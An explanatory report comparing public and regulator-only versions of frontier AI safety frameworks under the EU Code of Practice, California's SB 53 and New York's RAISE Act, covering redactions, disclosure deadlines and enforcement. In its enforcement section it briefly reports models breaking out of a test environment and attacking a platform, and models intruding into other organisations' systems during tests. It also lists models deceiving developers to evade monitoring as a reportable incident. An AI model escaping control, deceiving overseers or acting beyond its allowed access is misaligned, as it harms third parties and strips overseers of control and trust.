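# Public and regulator-only versions of frontier AI safety frameworks

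## What a safety framework is and why it may exist in more than one version

A safety framework is a developer's standing document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. American state law uses the term "frontier AI framework". California's statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". New York's law has the same wording.

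Both states define a "catastrophic" risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

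Most frameworks have the same parts. A developer picks a few risk categories, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each, it sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do for the danger to become serious. The developer runs evaluations to test whether a model has reached that threshold. If it has, the developer promises to have safeguards in place, such as filters on dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. A framework also names the people who judge the evidence and decide on release.

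OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, has three main categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in the biological and chemical category if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

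A safety framework commits a developer to take certain measures if a model has certain capabilities. Developers have had to act on such commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

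### From voluntary document to legal duty

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, though no law required them to. The practice spread after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments already included two levels of disclosure. Companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They would still share the more detailed information with trusted parties, including their home governments.

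Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They add that most risk management is still voluntary and that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. The California and New York legislatures gave nearly the same reason for doing so. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's law, says that publication was already industry best practice, but that not every developer was providing information consistent and sufficient enough to protect the public.

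**European Union.** The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes is a tenth of the figure in California. The requirement for a framework in the form described here comes from the Code of Practice, not the Act itself. The Code is voluntary and was published on 10 July 2025, and its Safety and Security chapter is for this small group of providers. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, while others must show it some other way. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Act's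 duties for these providers began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers, those whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have to publish a framework. The state's Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future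 of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Newsom had vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California State Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. The developer keeps any text it removes from its framework before publication, and the state does not receive it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final form on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The Act covers only models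 developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, implements the Act and can write further rules; the Attorney General brings the penalty cases and announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). Large developers must also register with DIGIT, which will publish a list of those that have (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, 2026), so outsiders will be able to see which companies accept that the law applies to them.

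The two state laws list the same ten subjects for a framework. Besides thresholds, safeguards and release decisions, a framework must cover the developer's use of outside standards and outside assessors, updates to the framework, security for unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, and the risks from using its own models in-house. The two requirements are nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster calls them identical, but California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A regulator could argue that New York's wording requires a more specific document, in which case a company with one framework for both states would have to meet New York's standard. No court has ruled on this because New York's law is not yet in force.

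Congress could still override the state laws, but it had not done so by the start of December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes states moving ahead in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. The White House followed with a legislative framework, and the Federal Trade Commission with a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

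The proposal most likely to matter is the FRONTIER Act, which reached the House on 23 July 2026 with the backing of Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan. It would require risk-management frameworks and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would also bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which could include a requirement to publish a framework. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of changes that would let more protective state laws survive, but she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not endorsed the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy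 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. A federal law that overrides the state requirements looks less likely than it did in the summer.

The number of state regimes is growing. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois has a law with similar requirements, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent compliance audits.

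### The framework, the report on one model and the incident report

Developers write two other kinds of safety document that readers easily confuse with the framework, and the disclosure rules for each are different.

| Document | Subject | Timing | Recipient in California and New York | Recipient under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Standing policy for all the developer's frontier models | Review at least once a year | Anyone, on the developer's website, less any redactions | The AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
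| Report on one model | How the policy worked out for that model | Before or at release | Anyone, as a "transparency report", less any redactions | The AI Office, as a "Model Report"; the public gets a summary at most |
| Incident report | One event that has already happened | California: 15 days. New York: 72 hours | A state office, in confidence | The AI Office |

A framework might commit a developer to test every new model for its ability to help a novice make a pathogen. The report on each model gives the result of that test. In California and New York, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a model at release, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document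 many developers already publish alongside a model.

An incident report is much shorter. On the state forms, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Qualifying events include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

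Large developers also send each state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries give the states the results of the assessments, but they do not replace the passages a developer has cut from its framework.

### Who reads a framework, and for what

The argument for more than one version is that a framework has several kinds of reader, some of them unwelcome. Suppose a developer writes that it will ask each new model a fixed set of virology questions, and that a score above 60 percent crosses its biological threshold. It also writes that a filter of a certain design will screen users' requests once a model crosses that threshold, and that a named officer must approve release.

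Members of the public and journalists would use the text to learn what the company has promised and whom to hold responsible. They need the threshold in plain words and the name of the decision-maker; the test questions would mean little to most of them. Researchers need the questions, the scoring method and the reasoning behind the 60 percent threshold to judge whether the test measures real danger and whether the threshold is sensible or merely convenient. They would also want to compare thresholds across developers.

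A competitor could use the same questions and scoring method without having to devise them, and might infer from the thresholds what the developer expects its next model to be able to do. An attacker would search the description of the filter for requests that get past it, or read the section on protecting model weights. Both state laws require a framework to cover the security of unreleased weights, so every compliant framework has at least one passage that would interest someone trying to steal them.

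Auditors would compare the text with the developer's internal records to check that the tests took place and that the officer approved the release. For that they need the exact commitments, including any too sensitive to publish. A regulator would compare the framework with the law and with the previous edition, and might then open an investigation. The wording matters especially in California and New York, because the law there requires large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks. New York's law lists failure to do so among the grounds for a penalty. A promise to test "regularly" is much harder for the Attorney General to enforce than a promise to test every new model before release.

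No single text serves all of these readers well. The 60 percent mark is valuable to a researcher and of modest use to an attacker, but the design of the filter is valuable to both. A developer that publishes everything therefore helps the attacker, but publishing only the harmless parts may leave the researcher with nothing to check.

A framework may therefore exist in more than one version. The *full version* is the framework with nothing removed. The *published version* is the framework, or a summary of it, that anyone can read. *Withheld text* is whatever is in the full version but not the published one. If the developer in the example blacks out the design of its filter, that passage is withheld text, and somebody with access to the full version could still read it. If the developer never wrote the design into its framework, the full and published versions are the same, and a regulator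 with the full version would learn no more about the filter than a member of the public.

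## The full copy for the EU AI Office and the summary for the public

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office the full version of its safety framework and, in some cases, publish a summary for the public. Both duties come from the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which has ten commitments divided into numbered "measures". The chapter's official text is *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces it online with a statement from the independent experts, including Zacherl, who led the drafting.

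### What the framework must contain

Measure 1.1 lists the contents. A framework needs a "high-level description" of the steps the developer takes, or plans to take, to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signatories must always consider four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs. The framework must also include:

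- the "trigger points" at which the developer runs lighter tests between full assessments, such as a certain amount of training compute, and the reasons for choosing them
- the risk tiers and other criteria by which the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, with a justification
- a high-level description of the safeguards that each tier calls for
- estimates of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far
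- whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process
- who inside the company is responsible for managing the risks
- how the developer will update the framework and approve the new text.

The risk tiers serve the same purpose as the capability thresholds in most existing frameworks. Measure 4.1 also requires the developer to define measurable tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and apply a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model or users find ways around the safeguards. A score of 60 percent on a fixed set of virology questions could serve as a tier because it is measurable, but the developer would have to justify choosing 60 rather than 50 and decide how to treat a model that scores 58.

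The timing estimates are more unusual. A developer can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, if its best model has reached the second of four biological tiers, it must estimate when one of its models will exceed that tier. The estimate gives the AI Office some warning. It would also give competitors a forecast of the developer's future products, so it is among the passages a developer is most likely to leave out of a public summary.

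The framework must show who oversees the management of systemic risk, who manages the risks directly, who supports and monitors that work, and who gives assurance that it is adequate. The Code presumes that a developer has met this requirement if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for developers, focuses on this measure because it most needs clarification.

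This part of Measure 1.1 requires only a "high-level description", so the AI Office may learn little from even an unredacted framework. For example, a developer could comply by describing a filter on dangerous requests in two sentences, which would leave the AI Office knowing little about the filter.

### Changelogs and self-assessments

Measure 1.3 requires each update to the framework to carry a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework has changed. A developer that raises its biological threshold, for instance, should record the change and the reason for it in the changelog.

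The developer must also assess its own framework every 12 months, counting from the release of the model. It must do so earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or its own adherence to it. A serious incident or a near miss can be such a ground, even one involving another company's model if that model is similar. The assessment has two parts:

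- **Adequacy.** The developer considers whether its measures suit its models as they are now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months.
- **Adherence.** The developer records any instances in which it failed to follow the framework since the last assessment, with the reasons. If these point to a risk of further failures, it writes a plan to prevent them.

The adherence record could reveal more than the framework because it would show where a company had broken its own rules. But the Code does not clearly require the company to send the record to anyone. Measure 1.4 requires the company to send the framework "and updates thereof", and an assessment that leaves the text unchanged is not an update. The AI Office could still ask for the record under the Code's provisions on supporting documents or its powers under the AI Act.

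### What the AI Office receives, and when

Measure 1.4 requires signatories to give the AI Office "(unredacted) access" to the framework, and to each update, within five business days of confirming it. The glossary defines a confirmed framework as one that has received the approvals required by the developer's own governance procedures, so the five days begin when the company approves it.

Measure 1.1 requires a developer to confirm its framework for the first time within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. A developer that used all the time available would give the AI Office about one week with the framework before release. The Code does not require the developer to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing the model. The deadline for updates is looser, since the developer only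 has to make them "as appropriate" and without undue delay after an assessment.

The Code requires "access" and does not say that the AI Office must receive a copy to keep. Measure 1.4 doesn't explain how access should work, but Measure 7.7, the parallel rule for Model Reports, gives a publicly accessible link and a sufficiently secure channel specified by the AI Office as examples. A developer that publishes its whole framework could presumably meet Measure 1.4 by sending the link. A developer that withholds text from the public would need the secure channel. Either way, the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to what the AI Office receives.

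Model Reports contain much more detail than frameworks. The developer must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions they would stop being acceptable. It must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe all safety measures in place and their limitations, supply the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything), and outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

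The AI Office should have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer can take up to 15 business days longer if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the developer's case for going ahead and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. It does not have to contain the evaluation results, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office saw them.

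Model Reports must also be free of redactions, but Measure 7.7 makes an exception for those "required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject". The exception is not limited to European laws, so an American developer could rely on American secrecy rules. Measure 1.4, which covers frameworks, has no such exception. The difference makes some sense, since a framework describes policy in general terms, while a Model Report contains test results that may touch on classified knowledge about weapons. But a developer could face a difficulty if its framework described a test for nuclear risks designed with a government agency, and the law of its home country later barred it from sharing that description. The chapter's preamble preserves confidentiality duties only to the extent that EU law requires them, which would not obviously help. The developer could keep its commitment by rewriting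 the framework without the passage, but the AI Office would then have an unredacted document that no longer mentioned the test.

Measure 10.1 covers documents that the developer keeps ready and hands over only when the AI Office asks. They include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures, and the developer must keep them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The developer must also keep track of its key decisions on risk and its reasons for relying on a particular method as best practice or state of the art, but it doesn't have to compile this information until asked. These records are the most likely place for a regulator to find out how a safety filter works.

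### The summarised version

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summarised version of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". This condition determines both whether they must publish anything and how much. Assessing and reducing the risks are the only purposes that count, so under this measure a company doesn't have to publish information that would help a journalist check whether it has kept its promises, unless that scrutiny would also help to make the model safer.

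A developer could argue that publication is rarely necessary because the AI Office and outside evaluators already examine the risks, using fuller documents than any summary. The argument for publication is that independent researchers find mistakes in tests that the AI Office and evaluators have missed, and that companies building products on a model need to know about its safeguards to avoid weakening them.

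The structure of the measure favours the second view. Later sentences say that publication "is not necessary" where a developer's models are no more dangerous than ones already judged safe. That exemption would have little point if publication were seldom necessary anyway. The European Commission analysis of responsibility allocation applies the same principle to the Code, reading each provision as having some practical effect. Still, this is an inference from the text, and a developer could reasonably reply that the exemption only identifies the clearest cases where publication is unnecessary.

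Where the duty applies, the developer publishes a summary of the framework rather than a redacted copy. The developer can also remove material from the summary to avoid undermining safety or security measures, which would cover the design of the filter or the defences around model weights. It can do the same to protect "sensitive commercial information", a phrase the chapter's glossary does not define. Measure 10.2 does not require the developer to mark or explain removals, so if a summary does not mention the filter, a reader cannot tell whether the developer removed the passage as sensitive, cut it for brevity or never wrote it.

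The Code also sets no minimum content for the summary of a framework, so a page of general principles might be enough. The public version of a Model Report, by contrast, must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. Developers must also publish updates, but the measure sets no deadline and does not mention the changelog. The table tracks one detail, the filter on dangerous requests, across the documents.

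| Document | What it must contain about the filter | Reader | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | High-level description of the safeguards for each tier | AI Office | Within five business days of confirmation |
| Model Report | Description of the filter, its robustness and its limitations | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Supporting records | Detailed description | AI Office | On request |
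| Summary of the framework | Nothing specified | Public, if necessary | No deadline |
| Summary of the Model Report | High-level description of safeguards, less any removals | Public, if necessary | No deadline |

#### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer does not have to publish a summary of its framework if all its models are "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. For Model Report summaries, the exemption applies to each model separately.

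Appendix 2 of the chapter sets out the comparison. A reference model must either have gone on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or have been through the full risk assessment with a Model Report in the AI Office's hands. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies if three things are true:

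- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, leaving aside negligible error and small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The exemption is of little use for a frontier developer's flagship models, because each new one is supposed to outperform the last. It could help a company that releases only smaller or older designs. A frontier developer could also use it to avoid publishing a report on a cheaper version of a model that has already been through the full process.

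Measure 10.2 leaves unclear whether a model must be similarly safe on every systemic risk to qualify for its exemption. Appendix 2 compares models on one systemic risk at a time, so a model could be similarly safe for cyberattacks but more dangerous for biology. The Code's exemption from six-monthly Model Report updates requires the model to be similarly safe "for each identified systemic risk", but Measure 10.2 omits those words. It therefore does not expressly prevent a developer from claiming the exemption based on a single risk. Doing so would still stretch the text, because the chapter's preamble requires signatories to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

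#### Who decides that publication is necessary

Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides whether a public summary is necessary, so in practice the developer decides first. The AI Office can disagree, and because the preamble requires signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance, the Office can use that guidance to settle what "necessary" means for all of them. The Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission describes as a body for applying the Code coherently. But the chapter has no procedure for resolving a dispute over a particular summary, and a developer that publishes nothing does not have to announce its reasons.

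The AI Office would also find it hard to punish a missing summary, because the Commission can fine developers for breaching the AI Act but not for breaching the voluntary Code. The Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, so the AI Office would have to argue that publishing the summary was needed to mitigate such a risk and that the developer's other measures were not enough. The AI Office could act more easily on a missing full version, because the Act lets it demand documents.

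### Whether public disclosure shrank during drafting

The experts who led the drafting published three drafts before the final text. The third was Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which was open for comment until 30 March 2025. Its sixteen commitments for models with systemic risk included one on public transparency. Signatories would publish "information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks" where necessary for those risks to be assessed and mitigated effectively.

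The final Code has ten commitments, and public transparency is now a measure under the last, "Additional documentation". The necessity test was already in the draft, so it was not a late concession to industry. The final text drops the draft's reference to public understanding and instead names the two documents a developer must summarise. This makes the duty more concrete but narrower, because it excludes information that helps the public understand a risk but appears in neither document.

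The commitments alone do not prove that developers now have to publish less. The draft left the extent and conditions of publication to Measure II.16.1, and the European Commission released the safety measures separately from the commitments. Publication seems to have lost some of its status and its broader purpose, while the test for when it is required stayed much the same.

The Code's terms for private disclosure to the AI Office also changed. Under the draft by Oliver and colleagues, signatories would have committed to offering the AI Office clarifications on request, including through interviews. The final chapter has no commitment to interviews, and most of what the AI Office can request under it is written material.

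The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, objected that the Code's third draft required developers to disclose only "contact details". The objection seems to refer to the separate Transparency chapter, which covers technical documentation for all general-purpose models. Under the final version of that chapter, developers must publish contact information through which the AI Office and companies building on their models can request documents, but the Code only encourages them to consider publishing the documents. Measure 10.2 goes further but applies only to developers whose models pose systemic risks.

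### Signatories and non-signatories

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include the largest developers, such as Google and OpenAI, as well as IBM, ServiceNow and Cohere, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but it has the same duties as the others for its framework and summary.

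Most of these companies probably do not need a framework. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk, according to their statement, which Zacherl reproduces. So a company's signature on the Code is not evidence that the AI Office has a safety framework from it.

Meta is the best-known company missing from the list of signatories. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that it declined to sign, citing concern that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

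The AI Act still applies to companies that do not sign. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- prepare technical documentation, which it makes available to companies building on the model and gives the AI Office on request
- have a copyright policy
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A provider of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission of the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The Commission's account does not mention a duty to write a safety framework in the Code's form, send it to the AI Office within five days or publish a summary. A non-signatory may well need a similar document to show that it manages the risks properly, but it can wait for the AI Office to ask. Of these items, the public is certain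 to see only the summary of training content.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year after the Act's duties began to apply, the AI Office could do little if a company did not cooperate. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes that year as a grace period in which providers would work with the AI Office towards compliance. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, recalls the supervision in those months as very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

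Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

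In late August, within a month of gaining its new powers, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, some on safety and security and others on copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the safety requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers secure their models and the physical infrastructure around them so that no person or AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

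The requests came after a summer of incidents. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had intruded into the systems of three organisations during tests. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman would not name the recipients, and describes such requests as a step that can precede a formal investigation. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. She also said that the Commission had enclosed guidelines on how to carry out an external evaluation.

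Reports differ on how many companies received requests and when. Euractiv put the copyright requests alone at more than 30 companies, while Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, gives more than 30 as the total. Borak's total is more likely, because Virkkunen later gave figures of about ten companies for safety and about twenty for copyright. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Euractiv and Borak had both reported the requests by the 26th.

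It is also unclear how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding and says that a provider can be fined for ignoring one. Euractiv agrees that companies have a legal duty to answer, but reports that the Commission would have to send a further request before it could fine a company for not responding. According to Mätzler, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which suggests that they were the first step before such a further request. A company that ignored its letter therefore probably risked a second, more formal demand before a fine. A false or misleading answer is riskier, since Mondaq notes that each request must warn of fines for giving one.

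OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, so they should already have given the AI Office their unredacted frameworks. The Commission still asked them about security, evaluators and monitoring. The July incidents may be enough to explain the questions, but a framework can also satisfy Measure 1.1 with a high-level description of these subjects. The Chinese companies had not promised the AI Office a framework, so the August letters may have been the first formal demand for any account of how they manage these risks.

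## The redacted version posted under California and New York law

Under the California and New York laws, a large frontier developer may redact the framework it posts online if it has a permitted reason and describes what it removed. Neither state automatically receives the full version, so officials there would have to find a way to get text that the EU's AI Office has access to.

### What California requires developers to publish

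SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, put it into practice, comply with it and publish it "clearly and conspicuously". Section 22757.12 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten matters. The framework must describe how the developer approaches:

1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework
2. defining and assessing the thresholds that show whether a model has dangerous capabilities
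3. applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. securing unreleased model weights against tampering or theft by insiders and outsiders
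8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself so that its staff carry out these processes
10. assessing and managing the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The list doesn't set a standard for any of these. A developer must describe its thresholds but can set them at any level, and unlike a signatory to the EU Code, it doesn't have to justify them. It also doesn't have to estimate when its models will cross a threshold. A framework written only for California could therefore tell readers less than one written for the AI Office, even before the developer redacts anything.

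A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification for the change. For example, if a developer raises its biological threshold from 60 to 75 percent on 1 March and on 10 March releases a model that scored 70 percent, it could publish the new threshold as late as 31 March, three weeks after the release. Its transparency report would have to summarise the risk assessment by the release date, but readers would not yet have the revised framework used in that assessment.

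SB 53 does not define "material", so the developer initially decides which changes count. Californians should still learn more about changes than the European public, because the EU Code requires a changelog only in the version for the AI Office.

### The redaction rule

Subdivision (f) of the same section allows redactions that are "necessary" to comply with state or federal law, to safeguard public safety or US national security, or to protect the developer's own trade secrets or cybersecurity. It covers every document that a developer publishes under the section, including transparency reports and the justification for changing the framework.

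The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows. A developer that removes two sentences about its servers might write "Controls on access to model weights, removed to protect cybersecurity." If the redacted text describes a test of nuclear knowledge designed with a government laboratory, even a label like that could reveal too much, and the developer could make it vaguer. SB 53 does not require a black bar or any indication of how much text is missing.

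The developer must also keep the removed text for five years. SB 53 doesn't specify when the five years begin. If they run from publication, a developer could destroy a passage from its 2026 framework in 2031 while still operating the models the passage covered.

A developer doesn't need approval to redact its framework and doesn't have to tell the state that it has done so. A large frontier developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish a "compliant document", and the Attorney General could argue that a framework with unnecessary redactions isn't one. But it would be hard to prove that a redaction was unnecessary without reading the missing passage.

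SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a contract with a defence agency forbade a developer to disclose a safeguard, the developer might therefore omit it without relying on any of the grounds in subdivision (f). New York's law has no such exception.

### What California receives, and how it could obtain the rest

SB 53 does not expressly empower any official to demand a developer's full, unredacted framework. The confidential material that the state receives, through its Office of Emergency Services, consists of incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use of models. A summary might state that engineers had used an unreleased model to write code for two months and that the model had not evaded monitoring in tests, but it would not have to include the passage on monitoring that the developer had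 cut from its public framework.

The summaries are due every three months. In California, a developer can set another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. In New York, the developer must agree on any other schedule with DIGIT, the office that implements the RAISE Act. Otherwise, DIGIT's parent department wants each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to the National Law Review.

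California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 but might bring a case without having seen the summaries. The law expressly allows the Office of Emergency Services to share incident reports with other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries, and only personnel with a specific need to know may see them. New York's law directs DIGIT to consider sending both kinds of document to the Attorney General.

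California's Attorney General could ask a developer for the withheld text, and a developer that wanted to avoid a dispute might hand it over. If the developer refused, the Attorney General would have only a few indirect ways to get it.

Employees are one possible source. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they give information to the Attorney General. These employees have probably read the full framework. They are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, so someone who only thought a redaction was unwise would not be covered.

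The state could also sue and seek the redacted passages through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The five-year retention rule would help by stopping the developer from destroying the text too soon. But the Attorney General would first need enough evidence to bring the case, and the best evidence might be in the redacted passages.

The Attorney General might also be able to subpoena the text under other laws before suing. SB 53 does not grant this power, but it leaves rights and remedies under existing law intact. A developer would probably contest a subpoena for its trade secrets or security measures, so the process could be slow.

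*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government to verify their claims. That description fits incident reports better than withheld text, which the state has no routine way to check. California has since passed laws on independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*), which may eventually offer another way to check the withheld text.

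### New York's two texts

The New York bill that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), would have given the public a redacted document and state officials a nearly complete one on request. The 2026 amendment repealed that text and replaced it with rules very close to California's.

| | 2025 text | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | "Safety and security protocol" with "appropriate redactions" | "Frontier AI framework" with redactions, each described and justified |
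| Copy sent to the state | The redacted version | None, unless DIGIT makes a rule |
| Officials' access to the full version | On request, less only what federal law requires the developer to redact | No provision |
| Retention | Unredacted copy with its revision history, while the model is deployed and for five more years | Removed text, for five years |
| Records of tests | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, kept for the same period | No equivalent |
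| Misleading statements | Ban on knowingly making false or misleading statements or omissions | Ban on materially false or misleading statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith |

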